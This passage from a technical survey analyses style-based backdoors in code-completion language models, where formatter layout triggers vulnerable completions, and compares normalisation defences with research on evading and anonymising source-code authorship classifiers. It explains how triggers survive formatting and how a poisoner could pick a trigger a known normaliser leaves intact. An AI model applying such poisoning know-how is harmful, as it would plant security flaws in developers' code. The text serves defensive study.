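The test changes very little, so the fall of six points is weak evidence that reformatting cannot erase the trigger. An older version of YAPF's source code, published by Google, lists 52 settings. Many of them affect only unusual code, such as the setting for calls to translation functions, and others matter only when a line is too long. The model may recognise the style by its indentation, but five settings drawn at random from that list would include the indent width less than one time in ten. The researchers do not report how much of the text the changes altered, so the result could mean that the model tolerates a different layout or that the layout hardly changed.

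Switching to another style involves more settings. In the same source code, the Google style specifies 13 settings on top of the PEP 8 style and the Facebook style specifies 11. Changing one to five settings is closer to how projects that use the same formatter differ from each other. For example, Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, has a YAPF configuration for some of its tools that starts from pep8 and specifies four settings, including a two-space indent and an 80-character line. The test therefore suggests that such minor adjustments would not protect a project whose style is close to the trigger. Chromium's configuration also shows that a project can end up with a style similar to YAPF's own without selecting it.

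In another test, Tran and colleagues changed the model instead of its input. They further trained the poisoned CodeQwen1.5-7B on about 8,000 secure scripts, divided evenly among the five styles. Around 1,500 were in the trigger style, so they directly contradicted the backdoor.

| Vulnerability | YAPF style, before → after (%) | Unformatted, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 97.6 → 88.6 | 2.8 → 20.5 |
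| Path traversal | 85.8 → 83.4 | 13.2 → 18.5 |
| Command injection | 90.7 → 82.3 | 22.3 → 41.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8 → 84.4 | 23.8 → 27.0 |

The backdoor survived, and the model became less safe on unformatted files. For input validation, vulnerable completions of unformatted code rose from 2.8 to 20.5 per cent, although the additional training data contained only secure code. Tran and colleagues don't explain the rise. Perhaps the model became worse at telling the styles apart and began to treat unformatted files as triggered, which would count against switching styles as a defence. The figures also need checking, because both command injection results after training, 82.3 and 41.6 per cent, are identical to those of a separate test without the mixture of styles, so one set may be in the wrong table.

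Neither test measures what a poisoned model does with a YAPF-formatted file that has been reformatted with Black. The changed settings leave most of the trigger style in place, and the mixed-style training changes the model but not the test inputs, which are still in YAPF's style. It is still reasonable to expect a rival formatter to erase the trigger, given how formatters work and the low rates on unformatted code.

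### When formatters stop layout triggers

Ye and colleagues ruled out layout triggers because formatters tend to remove them, whereas Tran and colleagues built their whole attack on layout. Both choices can be right, because whether a layout trigger works depends on which layout the attacker chooses and when the formatter runs.

An attacker might post poisoned examples with an odd layout, such as two spaces before every closing bracket. A formatter removes that layout, whether the developer runs it on the training data or on the finished model's inputs. Ye and colleagues are right that the trigger is useless in these cases.

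Their argument fails if the odd layout is the formatter's own output. A stable formatter n leaves its own output unchanged, so n(n(x)) = n(x). If the attacker's trigger operation t is n, then n(t(x)) = t(x), and running the formatter again leaves the trigger in place. Whether any layout trigger reaches the model depends on the last formatter run on the file before the model reads it. The attack of Tran and colleagues works because the developer's own formatter runs last, in a style the attacker has chosen.

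The two attacks also differ in who controls training. Ye and colleagues consider an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset, so the developer can still format all of it. Formatting it even in the attacker's preferred style should weaken the backdoor, for the same reason as with loop headers. Tran and colleagues consider an attacker who trains the model and then delivers it to users. Those users have no training data to format and can only change the model's input.

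### Choosing the style

Choosing a style is therefore a security decision for anyone who formats a model's inputs. Most teams choose a style for readability or accept the default, but if that style is a poisoned model's trigger, formatting the input can cause the model to generate vulnerable code. The user doesn't know which style is the trigger, so avoiding YAPF because of one paper would not help against an attacker who chose Black.

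Picking a style at random for each request would not help much either. Suppose the trigger is YAPF's style and the tool is equally likely to choose any of the five styles. If the other four had the same effect as unformatted code, which no one has tested, the share of completions with missing input validation would be 0.2 × 90.9 + 0.8 × 5.8, or about 23 per cent. That is lower than the 90.9 per cent for a developer who always uses YAPF, but about four times the 5.8 per cent for one who uses no formatter.

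A fixed style helps even if the user cannot guess the trigger. If every file goes through the same formatter, a pure layout trigger is present in either all inputs or none. If it is in none, the backdoor does no harm while the formatter is in place. A backdoor that fires on every file is easy to find, provided the user first tests the model on files in exactly that style and scans the completions for vulnerabilities. At success rates like those for input validation, a few dozen completions would be enough. Testing the model in the same style used in practice therefore matters more than which style the user chooses.

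Testing a model on code in only one style would miss the backdoor if the developers' own files used another. HumanEval scores, for instance, gave only an indirect hint of it. A buyer who does not plan to format inputs could run the same security test on the same scripts in several styles. A large difference between styles would be a strong warning. The original Qwen model's rates differed by at most 1.7 points between YAPF-formatted and unformatted copies of the real scripts, while the poisoned models' rates differed by 34 to 86 points.

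The guarantee covers only triggers that consist entirely of layout. An attacker could make the backdoor require both a certain layout and a particular import, and tests on files without that import would miss it. The guarantee also assumes that the model works well in the chosen style. *The Stylistic Blind Spot* describes a tool that rewrites coding benchmark tasks in different styles, and language models' performance on the variants was unstable. Anyone who imposes a style should therefore check code quality as well as security.

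Restoring the developer's layout afterwards is simple. The tool can run the project's own formatter on the file once the completion is in place.

### Code that does not parse

A completion model usually receives a file that is unfinished, and most Python formatters cannot process it. Here is a typical prompt:

```python
def read_report(name):
    # complete this function

print(read_report("march"))
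```

Python requires at least one statement in a function, and a comment does not count as one. A file with a function that contains only a comment therefore has no valid syntax tree, and Black rejects it. According to an older introduction to Black, users can skip its comparison of the syntax trees before and after formatting, but this doesn't help because Black must still parse the code to decide where to break lines.

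The example prompt in *Poison with Style* has the same defect. Tran and colleagues avoided the problem by formatting each complete script and then removing a function, so all the code around the gap was in YAPF style. In real use, an editor that formats on saving leaves the older parts of a file in the trigger style, while lines typed since the last save have whatever layout the developer gave them. No experiment shows how much of a file must be in the trigger style for the backdoor to work.

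Unfinished code is a bigger problem for the defence than for the attack. The developer's formatter can insert the trigger at any earlier point when the file was complete, but a defensive formatter has to run when the developer asks for a completion, often in the middle of a statement.

For a gap like the one above, a tool could insert Python's empty statement `pass`, format the file, and then remove the statement. If the developer has stopped after `return open(os.path.join(`, the tool would also have to invent an argument and close the brackets, then find the original position in the reformatted text. It could instead format only the complete functions, but a few lines in the trigger style may then remain in the unfinished one. C and C++ are easier because clang-format can format fragments of a program.

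The tool also needs a rule for files that it cannot format. If it passes them on unchanged, any trigger in them reaches the model, and this will happen routinely, without any effort by the attacker. If it withholds the completion, the developer loses the model's help in the middle of a line, where completion is most useful. A compromise is to send only the parts that the tool managed to format, though this gives the model less context.

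## Normalising programs before identifying their author

None of the backdoor studies described so far tested a full set of style rules against an attacker who knows those rules. Researchers ran that experiment earlier in a neighbouring field, authorship attribution, which identifies who wrote a program from its style. The attacker there edits a finished program to fool the classifier and does not poison its training data, so the success rates don't carry over to backdoors. But both fields use the same defence, rewriting the code before it reaches the model.

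### How a classifier recognises a programmer

An attribution classifier learns from programs whose authors are known. It can use layout (such as indentation), the frequency of particular words and symbols, and patterns in the syntax tree. In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) attacked two of the best classifiers of the time. One, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), uses words, symbols and syntax. The other, an LSTM (a neural network that reads sequences), uses only words and symbols.

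The test data was 1,632 C++ files from Google Code Jam, a programming contest, by 204 programmers who had all solved the same eight problems. The classifiers trained on solutions to seven problems and had to identify who wrote each solution to the eighth, so they could not rely on what a program was for. The random forest was right 90.4 per cent of the time and the LSTM 88.4 per cent, whereas guessing would be right about 0.5 per cent of the time.

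Quiring and colleagues had already run clang-format on every file, so layout contributes almost nothing to these accuracies. In a separate test, a classifier that used only layout features identified 27.5 per cent of the authors from unformatted code and 4.5 per cent after formatting. The researchers apparently formatted only the test programs, in which case part of the drop may come from the difference in style between the training and test programs.

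### Edits that mislead the classifier

The attack uses 36 automatic editing tools that change a program's style and are meant to keep its behaviour. One turns a `for` loop into a `while` loop and another replaces C++ output with C's `printf`. Others change data types, names or braces.

A single edit often does not change the classifier's prediction, so the attacker has to find a combination that works. Quiring and colleagues used Monte-Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. The search tries sequences of up to five edits and submits each resulting program to the classifier, which returns a score for every author. It then chooses the opening edit whose sequences scored best on average, applies it, and repeats the search from the edited program. The attacker needs the scores but need not know how the classifier works.

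When the aim was only to avoid recognition, the attack succeeded on 99 per cent of the programs that the classifiers had attributed correctly. In most of these programs, it had to change fewer than five lines, and the files averaged 74 lines.

Imitating a chosen person is harder. In a sample of 20 programmers, the random forest attributed the code to the chosen person in 77.3 per cent of attempts, and the LSTM did so in 81.3 per cent. In these attempts, the attacker could copy names and type definitions from two other files by that person. Without those files, the rates were 71.2 and 69.1 per cent. An attacker who could not query the random forest, and practised on a substitute trained on different files, still succeeded 52 per cent of the time.

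The edited programs gave the right output on the contest's test inputs, although this does not prove that they always behave like the originals. They also looked fairly normal. Fifteen students and professionals each judged six files, knowing that the attack had edited three of them, and were right 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the standard error with 90 judgements is about 5 points, so they may have done little better than chance.

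### One form for every variant

*Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) proposed a defence called normalize-and-predict. The defender normalises the training programs, trains the classifier on them, and normalises every new program before classifying it.

Their guarantee starts from a list of edits that the attacker may make, in any order and any number. Link two programs whenever one edit turns one of them into the other. All programs connected by a chain of such links form a group. A classifier resists the attack throughout a group exactly when it gives the same answer for every member. A normaliser n achieves this for any classifier f if it maps the whole group to one member, because then every variant x′ that the attacker can make from x satisfies

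n(x′) = n(x), and therefore f(n(x′)) = f(n(x))

In the earlier backdoor notation, n erases every trigger operation t that the attacker can build from the listed edits. The equation does not depend on how f was trained, so it also holds for a backdoored model. It guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, but that answer may still be wrong because n itself may insert the trigger into the program.

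Even with an honest classifier, merging variants costs accuracy. Suppose two programmers submit the same program equally often, except that one always writes `for` and the other `while`. An ordinary classifier can tell them apart until somebody swaps the loops. After normalisation the programs are identical, so no classifier can be right more than half the time, but no swap can make it worse. In general, the highest accuracy possible after normalisation is

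Σ_i max_a P(program in group i, author a)

A classifier achieves the maximum accuracy by always predicting the most likely author for each group. Adding an edit to the attacker's list can merge two groups, which lowers this maximum or leaves it unchanged.

Wang and colleagues prove that normalising programs first is the best any classifier can do against the same attacker, provided every edit can be reversed. If some edits are one-way, normalisation can reduce accuracy unnecessarily. In their example, a program that accounts for 2 per cent of the data can be turned into either of two others, each accounting for 49 per cent, but neither of those can be turned into anything else. Normalisation puts all three in one group, so the classifier gets about half of them right. A classifier that accepted errors on the rare program could be right 98 per cent of the time, whatever the attacker did. At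 least one edit in the attack by Quiring and colleagues is one-way, because it widens number types and never narrows them.

### The rules in practice

The attack has 42 options in all, since some of its tools can edit in two directions. Wang and colleagues wrote rules to undo 35 of those options.

| Area | Form that the normaliser imposes |
|---|---|
| Control flow | `while` instead of `for`; one condition per `if` |
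| Data types | `long long` for whole numbers and `double` for fractions; 0 and 1 for true and false; C++ vectors and strings instead of C arrays |
| Declarations | Loop variables declared in the loop's header; no type aliases, unused functions or unused global variables |
| Input and output | C++ functions; standard input and output instead of files |
| Other | No braces around single statements; an explicit `return` at the end of `main` |

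Some of these rules can change a program's results, since `double` rounds differently from `float`. That is acceptable because only the classifier reads the normalised program and nobody runs it.

Finding the exact form for a group could require listing every variant, and the number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of edits. Wang and colleagues therefore tested an approximation called FastNorm, which applies any rule that fits until none does. FastNorm counts 16 features that the rules are meant to remove, such as `for` loops and C-style output calls. Each rule has to lower the total by at least one, so the process must stop.

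Stopping is not enough for the guarantee, because two variants might stop at different forms. Take these two loops, which the attack can convert into each other:

```cpp
/* variant 1 */
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { work(i); }

/* variant 2 */
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) { work(i); }
```

If the tool first moves the declaration into the header, variant 1 becomes variant 2 and both end as the same `while` loop. If it converts the loops first, variant 1 could begin with `int i; i = 0;` and variant 2 with `int i = 0;`. The published algorithm does not specify the order of these steps, so the proof covers an ideal normaliser. Only experiments can show how close FastNorm comes to it.

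### Accuracy with and without an attack

Wang and colleagues used the same 204 programmers and the same two kinds of classifier. They compared normalisation with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked programs labelled with their correct authors. Adversarial training was feasible only for the LSTM. The table shows the percentage of programs attributed to the right author.

| Attack | Random forest | Random forest, normalised | LSTM | LSTM, adversarial training | LSTM, normalised |
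|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 76.1 | 88.4 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| The 35 edits with a rule | 13.2 | 72.3 | 21.1 | 30.8 | 73.7 |
| All 42 edits | 0.8 | 70.2 | 0.9 | 25.1 | 71.5 |
| Only the 7 edits without a rule | 10.2 | 37.3 | 21.1 | 26.2 | 49.9 |

Without an attack, normalisation lowered accuracy by 14.3 points for the random forest and 9.7 for the LSTM, but it raised accuracy under the full attack from about 1 to about 70 per cent. With an ideal normaliser, the 35 edits that have a rule would have no effect. In the test they lowered accuracy by 3.8 points for the random forest and 5.0 for the LSTM (the paper's text gives 4.0), so FastNorm merges most variants but not all.

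The comparison with adversarial training favours normalisation more than it should. Generating each attacked program takes minutes, so Wang and colleagues trained the LSTM against a much weaker search, and the training still took more than 20 days. The classifier was right about 60 per cent of the time against the weak search but only 25.1 per cent against the full one. A defender with more computing power might get better results from adversarial training, although normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours.

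### An attacker who knows the rules

In the last row of the table, the attacker starts from the normalised program and uses only the seven edits that FastNorm ignores, so the normaliser undoes none of the changes. Accuracy fell to 37.3 per cent for the random forest and 49.9 per cent for the LSTM.

These seven edits are also among the 42 of the full attack, which left accuracy at about 70 per cent. An attacker with more options should never do worse, so much of the full attack's search must have gone to edits that the normaliser reversed. The 70 per cent therefore measures resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. The strongest attacker with all 42 edits would bring accuracy at least as low as the figures in the last row.

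Even when the attacker knew the rules, both classifiers were 27 to 29 points more accurate against the seven edits with normalisation than without it.

FastNorm ignores two main kinds of edit. It does not move the body of a function into the code that calls it, because other files in a large project may need the function. It also leaves names unchanged, because they help to identify the author. Changing names is valuable to an attacker, however. In the original attack by Quiring and colleagues, edits that copy a person's names and type definitions made up 38 per cent of the edits behind successful imitations against the random forest, and 48 per cent against the LSTM.

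Consistent renaming would block those edits but would probably lower accuracy on unedited programs further. A defender against backdoors can usually rename more freely, because detecting a defect does not depend on knowing who chose the names.

### Training on many styles instead

*RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trains the classifier on each program in many styles instead of reducing many styles to one. It rewrites every training program in the style of each other author but keeps the true author's name as the label, so that easily copied habits are no longer reliable clues. It also makes small style changes to the programs and trains parts of the network on these versions, alongside the whole network.

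Li and colleagues described 23 style features for C, C++ and Java and used them to build a new attack. The attack compares a program with the target author's habits and changes whatever differs, without querying the classifier after each edit. It takes 1.5 seconds per program on average, compared with 2,417 seconds for the tree search.

Across two classifiers and four datasets, RoPGen reduced the average success rate of attempts to avoid recognition from 65 to 24 per cent, and of attempts to imitate a chosen author from 28 to 6 per cent. Results differed widely between attacks. The next table gives attack success rates in per cent on the Code Jam programs, for a classifier of the same type as the LSTM above. The tree search could make at most three edits.

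| Training | Tree search: avoid recognition | Tree search: imitate | Style copying: avoid recognition | Style copying: imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 22.2 | 94.8 | 43.9 |
| Programs in other authors' styles added | 80.6 | 25.7 | 15.8 | 3.2 |
| RoPGen without those programs | 61.3 | 27.0 | 65.0 | 25.0 |
| Full RoPGen | 58.3 | 19.4 | 15.0 | 3.4 |

Adding programs in other authors' styles to the training data almost stopped the style-copying attack, which uses the same rewriting method, but barely affected the tree-search attack. When Li and colleagues instead added only programs produced by the tree search, that attack's success fell to 61.4 per cent, but style copying succeeded every time. Training on many styles therefore protects best against edits that the defender has anticipated, much like a normaliser with missing rules.

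This classifier's accuracy on unedited programs rose from 88.2 to 92.1 per cent, whereas normalisation lowered it by about 10 points. A second classifier, which reads paths through the syntax tree, fell from 84.8 to 67.6 per cent on the same data, so the gain does not hold for every classifier. Training the second classifier took 98 minutes instead of about one.

Normalisation seems to have resisted the tree search better. If a classifier is right on 92.1 per cent of programs and 58.3 per cent of attacks on it succeed, it stays right on about 38 per cent. The normalised LSTM was right on 71.5 per cent under the full attack and 49.9 per cent against an attacker who knew its rules, without the three-edit limit. This comparison is rough, because Li and colleagues attacked programs by only 20 of the programmers.

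RoPGen might weaken a style trigger, although Li and colleagues did not test it on backdoors. Rewriting correctly labelled programs in many styles would put the trigger into some of them. Ye and colleagues found that their attack became less effective as its pattern became more common in clean data.

### Language models as judges and authors

Recent studies use language models as judges, as rewriters and as the authors to be identified. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tests them as judges on the same 204 programmers. The model compares two programs, one of which may be an imitation produced by the tree search. Accuracy reached 70 per cent with prompts that warned of such manipulation. This figure is not comparable with the normalised LSTM's 71.5 per cent, because the LSTM had to pick one author out of 204.

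Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rewrite programs to try to stop a random forest from identifying their author. Success depended heavily on the prompt, and it was difficult to keep the programs working. Both models are now several generations old.

Much of the newest work is about identifying which language model wrote a program. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* covers 50,000 server programs by 20 models and tests how accurately they can be attributed after standard tools have transformed them. Minifiers remove comments and spacing, and the tool Terser also shortens names ("mangling"). The researchers also obfuscated a separate copy of each program and then partly restored it. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their best classifier, a modified CodeT5.

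| Version of the code | Five GPT models | Twenty models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8 | 86.0 |
| Mangled | 90.0 | 83.6 |
| Obfuscated, then partly restored | 89.9 | 79.9 |

Removing layout, comments and names therefore lowered scores by at most 6 points. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), removing only the comments from C programs lowered scores by 2 to 3 points when the choice was between two models and by about 7 when it was between five. These small losses seem to conflict with *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), which states that attribution becomes less robust after reformatting or automated style normalisation. Training may explain the difference, because the JavaScript classifiers were trained on each transformed version before being tested on it, whereas a classifier trained only on ordinary code has no experience of the new style.

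*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) describes the closest recent counterpart to the normalisers discussed earlier. Its normaliser removed comments, documentation and type annotations from short Python solutions written by language models, renamed local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on, and regenerated the code from the syntax tree. The solutions passed exactly the same tests as before.

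After normalisation, 26 to 33 per cent of the paired solutions became identical for three pairings of models, up from at most 2 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe this merging in theory, and no classifier can separate those pairs. When GPT-5 wrote one of the two solutions, only 7 to 11 per cent of pairs became identical. The solutions averaged 7 to 20 lines, and longer programs would presumably be identical less often.

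On the pairs that still differed, the result depended on the judge. When asked to pick its own solution over one by Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5 was right 81.9 per cent of the time before normalisation and 45.2 per cent after, which is no better than chance. A simple classifier trained for the task still identified the author in 93 to 96 per cent of GPT-5's pairs and 58 to 83 per cent of the others. Length was one remaining clue, as choosing the longer program found GPT-5's solution in 97.5 per cent of its pairs with Grok before normalisation and 85.2 per cent after.

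A backdoored model learns from examples, so it resembles the trained classifier more than the untrained judge. It could in principle learn to react to any differences that remain after normalisation, but a difference that identifies an author may not work as a trigger. The greater length of GPT-5's programs helps identify them only when they are compared with other solutions to the same problem, while a backdoored model has to detect its trigger in a single program without reacting to other long programs.

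## Hiding an author from a classifier that adapts

Wang and colleagues normalised programs so that a classifier could still recognise people who disguise their style. An author who wants to stay anonymous can run the same kind of tool on a program before publishing it. Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, tested how well this works by comparing a normaliser with style imitation and with two obfuscators, tools that make code hard to understand without changing what it does. Much of the protection disappeared once the classifier had trained on programs changed in the same way. In a peer-reviewed version with the same title, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2024) added code from real projects on GitHub.

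Horlboge and colleagues are mainly concerned about people who write software to get around censorship. In November 2023, more than 20 developers of such tools removed them from public repositories at about the same time, apparently under pressure in China. The researchers know of no government that has used automated attribution, but any code a developer has published under their real name could serve as training data for it.

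### What counts as anonymous

An author who makes the classifier name the wrong person may still be identified, because investigators may also look into the second and third names on its list. The definition of anonymity therefore uses the classifier's confidence in each of n suspects. A program is k-anonymous if the classifier assigns the true author the same confidence as at least k − 1 other suspects and no suspect alone has the highest confidence. Because the author doesn't know which classifier the investigators use, universal k-anonymity requires this to hold for every possible classifier.

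Horlboge and colleagues prove that no algorithm can make programs universally k-anonymous. Suppose two people have written equivalent programs and a tool anonymises both. If the results differ anywhere, some classifier can tell the authors apart by looking for that difference. The tool must therefore turn equivalent programs into identical text, but the halting problem rules out such a perfect normaliser.

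Taken literally, the definition is even harder to meet than the proof suggests. A classifier that always assigns the same suspect a 90 per cent probability is as accurate as guessing, which is all the definition requires of a classifier, and no program is anonymous against it. The theorem is more useful as a statement about removing every difference between equivalent programs. It doesn't show how hard it is to hide from one particular classifier.

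For their experiments, Horlboge and colleagues use a weaker measure, the uncertainty score. It takes the true author together with the k − 1 suspects whose confidences are closest to the author's, and subtracts the spread of these k values from 1:

u_k = 1 − (highest confidence − lowest confidence)

With confidences of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 for four suspects and k = 3, the score is 0.3 if the first suspect is the author and 0.9 if the second is. As a rule of thumb, an author counts as protected if the score is above 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of suspects. For 30 suspects, this threshold is about 0.967.

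### A normaliser, an imitator and two obfuscators

The normaliser has 13 rules for C code. It numbers all names that the program defines, reduces the variety of data types, turns `switch` statements into chains of `if` and puts braces around every body. Wang and colleagues unified loops and kept names, whereas this normaliser replaces names and has no rule for loops. Applied to the earlier function `count_neg`, the published rules would give roughly this:

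```c
int func_0(int *var_0, int var_1) {
  int var_2 = 0;
  int var_3 = 0;
  for (;;) {
    if (var_3 >= var_1) {
      break;
    } else {
      if (var_0[var_3] < 0) {
        var_2++;
      }
      var_3++;
    }
  }
  return var_2;
}
```

The fragment `_rb` is gone, but the empty loop header remains. Another rule expands `i+=1` to `i=i+1`. This would remove a trigger based on `i+=1`, which Ye and colleagues give as an example of a rare variant, but would install the trigger if an attacker had chosen `i=i+1`.

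For imitation, Horlboge and colleagues reused the tree search of Quiring and colleagues, which has to query a classifier while it runs. The two obfuscators, Stunnix and Tigress, need no classifier. Stunnix replaces names with meaningless strings and writes text as character codes, but it keeps the structure of the program. Tigress also changes the structure. It merges functions, hides library calls behind memory addresses and "virtualises" the code, translating it into instructions for an invented machine and adding an interpreter to run them. A reader then sees the interpreter instead of the original loops and conditions.

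A normaliser gives many versions of a program the same text, but an obfuscator with a random seed can produce different text each time it runs. Two runs of Tigress on the same file, for example, give different results. If n in the earlier notation is such an obfuscator, n(t(x)) will differ from n(x) even if the trigger has disappeared, so a defender can't confirm erasure by comparing the two texts.

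### Accuracy before and after the classifier adapts

The main data consists of 240 C programs from Google Code Jam, written by 30 people who each solved the same eight problems. The two classifiers, a random forest and a recurrent neural network, use the methods that Quiring and colleagues attacked. They trained on solutions to seven problems and predicted who wrote each solution to the eighth. Horlboge and colleagues first expanded all macros, removed comments and ran clang-format, so the classifiers could not use macros, comments or the original formatting as clues, even in unprotected programs.

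In the unaware setting, the classifier trained on ordinary programs and was tested on changed ones. In the adaptive setting, its training data depended on the technique. Investigators might not notice that someone has normalised a program or imitated another author's style, so for these techniques the classifier trained on both the original and the changed version of each program. Obfuscated code is easy to spot, so for Stunnix and Tigress it trained only on obfuscated code. The table shows the percentage of programs the classifier attributed to the right author.

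| Technique | Random forest, unaware | Random forest, adapted | Neural network, unaware | Neural network, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | – | 75.4 | – |
| Normalisation | 20.4 | 53.3 | 14.6 | 52.9 |
| Imitation | 11.7 | 68.8 | 5.0 | 56.3 |
| Stunnix | 37.1 | 62.5 | 39.2 | 50.4 |
| Tigress | 3.3 | 24.6 | 3.3 | 12.1 |

On Tigress's output, both unaware classifiers did no better than guessing, which would be right 3.3 per cent of the time. The standard deviation for both is zero, so they got exactly one of the 30 programs right for every problem, as they would if they named the same person for every obfuscated file. They had never seen anything like Tigress's output, so their failure is weak evidence about how much style it contained. After training on obfuscated code, the random forest recognised 59 of the 240 programs and the neural network 29, compared with the 8 expected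 from guessing.

The same caution applies to Stunnix. Retraining restored 25 of the 32 points the random forest had lost, so most of the loss came from unfamiliar code rather than missing traces of the author's style.

The adapted figures for normalisation and imitation overstate how well the classifiers recognised disguised programs, because the test set contained the original of each program as well as the disguised version. Horlboge and colleagues don't report results for the two separately. If accuracy on the originals stayed at 68.8 per cent for the random forest and 75.4 per cent for the neural network, accuracy on the normalised programs was only about 38 and 30 per cent. Those figures are still roughly double the unaware ones and far above guessing, but they don't support their conclusion that normalisation offers almost no defence.

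The random forest's result for imitation also needs checking, because its accuracy of 68.8 per cent and its standard deviation are identical to those for unprotected programs, although the test set was different. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

Horlboge and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,284 GitHub files by 81 developers, holding back one repository per developer for testing. Real projects differ in what they do, which makes style harder to isolate, and accuracy without protection was only 28.4 per cent for the random forest and 34.6 per cent for the neural network. Imitation gave no protection because its edits were designed for contest code. Normalisation and Stunnix lowered accuracy only slightly, even before the classifier adapted to them. Tigress again reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, about 1 per cent, but after adaptation the better classifier reached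 8 per cent.

The average for the contest data hides large differences between developers. The adapted neural network tended to identify an author either with high confidence or not at all, so some developers were almost perfectly hidden while others were fully exposed. Developers who can't test the investigators' classifier can't tell which group they are in.

### The traces that survive

Horlboge and colleagues deleted parts of an original program, obfuscated the rest and measured how the classifier's confidence changed, to find out what identified the program's author. OSEQL and CodePurify look for triggers in a similar way. Horlboge and colleagues found four kinds of trace.

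- **Text in the program.** Normalisation and imitation leave strings unchanged, and Stunnix only encodes them. Tigress builds each string while the program runs, but the length of the code that does this reveals the length of the string.
- **Included libraries.** The normaliser and Stunnix keep the `#include` lines. Tigress copies the contents of the library's header file into the program instead, which a classifier can recognise just as easily.
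- **Library calls.** Most calls survive every technique except Tigress, and even Tigress leaves hints about them.
- **Overall structure.** Only Tigress changes how the author has organised the program.

The hints about library calls show how easily a tool can miss something. The C functions `abs` and `close` both take one whole number and return one, so a call through a memory address should look the same for both. Tigress, however, copies the parameter's name from the header file when it describes the function's type:

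```c
(int (*)(int __x))       /* abs */
(int (*)(int filedes))   /* close */
```

Horlboge and colleagues then removed these clues one after another. They padded strings to a minimum length, deleted the parameter names, included every standard header in every program, and added at least one call to every library function in the dataset. When retrained on the new output, the random forest was right 7.1 per cent of the time and the neural network 5.8 per cent, both close to chance.

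Some of these changes hide a trace by adding it to everyone's programs. For example, a header that appears in every program no longer identifies an author. A defender could not safely do the same to the inputs of a backdoored model, because adding every common library call could also add the trigger.

Horlboge and colleagues' success also depended on being able to query the classifiers after every change and knowing which library functions the dataset contained. They stress that a developer in hiding would have neither advantage, and a classifier with new features might find traces that theirs did not use.

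### Protection and readability

The author in this scenario prefers readable code and uses strong obfuscation only as a last resort. Other people have to review an open-source program before they can trust it, which matters especially for software that protects its users from a government. Horlboge and colleagues did not measure readability, so the right-hand column in the next table is a judgement based on what each tool does. The accuracy figures are for the contest data after adaptation, and those for normalisation and imitation are the estimates for changed programs alone.

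| Technique | Random forest (%) | Neural network (%) | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | about 38 | about 30 | Structure stays clear, but names lose their meaning |
| Imitation | about 69 | about 37 | Close to ordinary code |
| Stunnix | 62.5 | 50.4 | Structure remains, but names and text are unreadable |
| Tigress | 24.6 | 12.1 | Incomprehensible by design |
| Tigress with clues removed | 7.1 | 5.8 | Incomprehensible by design |

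On these estimates, normalisation hides the author better than Stunnix and leaves the code easier to read. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifiers in the Stunnix test trained only on obfuscated code, while those in the normalisation test trained on a mixture. Investigators who noticed the normalisation could train on normalised programs alone. Wang and colleagues did so with a different set of rules, and accuracy fell by only 10 to 14 points. Tigress protects much better than any readable option, but few people would review or maintain its output.

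Horlboge and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to change the style of their contest programs. Of the rewritten programs, 11 per cent had syntax errors and another 37 per cent crashed or behaved differently from the originals. Pordanesh and Tan had similar trouble with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but current models would probably do better.

### Authors and triggers

The anonymity results seem discouraging for removing backdoors by normalising code, since a classifier adapted to the normaliser recovered much of its accuracy. Whether this applies to triggers depends on what each party learns and at what stage.

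| | Hiding an author | Removing a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Who transforms the code | The author, before publishing it | The model's developer or user, before the model reads it |
| Who learns | The investigators' classifier, from programs by known authors | The model under attack, from data that the attacker has partly altered |
| Signal that must vanish | Every trace that sets the author apart | The pattern that the model links to the attacker's output |
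| What adaptation means | Retraining the classifier on transformed programs | Choosing a trigger that the known normaliser leaves intact |

An author unintentionally leaves many weak traces in code. No single library call or data type identifies a person, but a classifier can combine dozens of such habits, so removing half of them may do little to hide the author. A poisoner, by contrast, needs only one reliable signal and can choose it.

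A poisoner who knows the normaliser is more dangerous than the classifier's accuracy suggests, because the poisoner can choose the trigger. Retraining a classifier on normalised code is comparable to moving a trigger to a feature that the normaliser leaves unchanged. But the classifier can use only the habits that happen to remain, and it correctly attributed perhaps a third of the normalised programs. The poisoner can pick the strongest remaining feature and put it into every poisoned example. With the 13 rules above, that feature could be a loop form. A normaliser that covered loops would still have to keep the program's library calls, which also helped the adapted classifier identify authors.

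A poisoner has to choose a trigger that is rare in clean code, while an attribution classifier can also use common features. For example, a preference for `int` over `long` can help identify an author, but it would make a poor trigger because so many programs share it.

The comparison also fails on timing. Investigators can retrain their classifier whenever a new anonymiser appears. An attacker can't change a poisoned model that someone has already downloaded, so a user who adds a normaliser afterwards acts last. The user's position is closer to that of an author facing an unaware classifier. The attacker can still prepare for likely changes, as Tran and colleagues did when they trained a backdoor to tolerate altered formatter settings, but can't respond to the particular normaliser the user picks.

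A defender who moves last loses some accuracy, because the model was not trained on normalised code. When the random forest had not been trained on transformed code, even the 13 readable rules cut its accuracy from 68.8 to 20.4 per cent. Defect detection depends much less on style than attribution does, so it should lose less accuracy, but a defender should measure the loss on clean code before relying on a normaliser.

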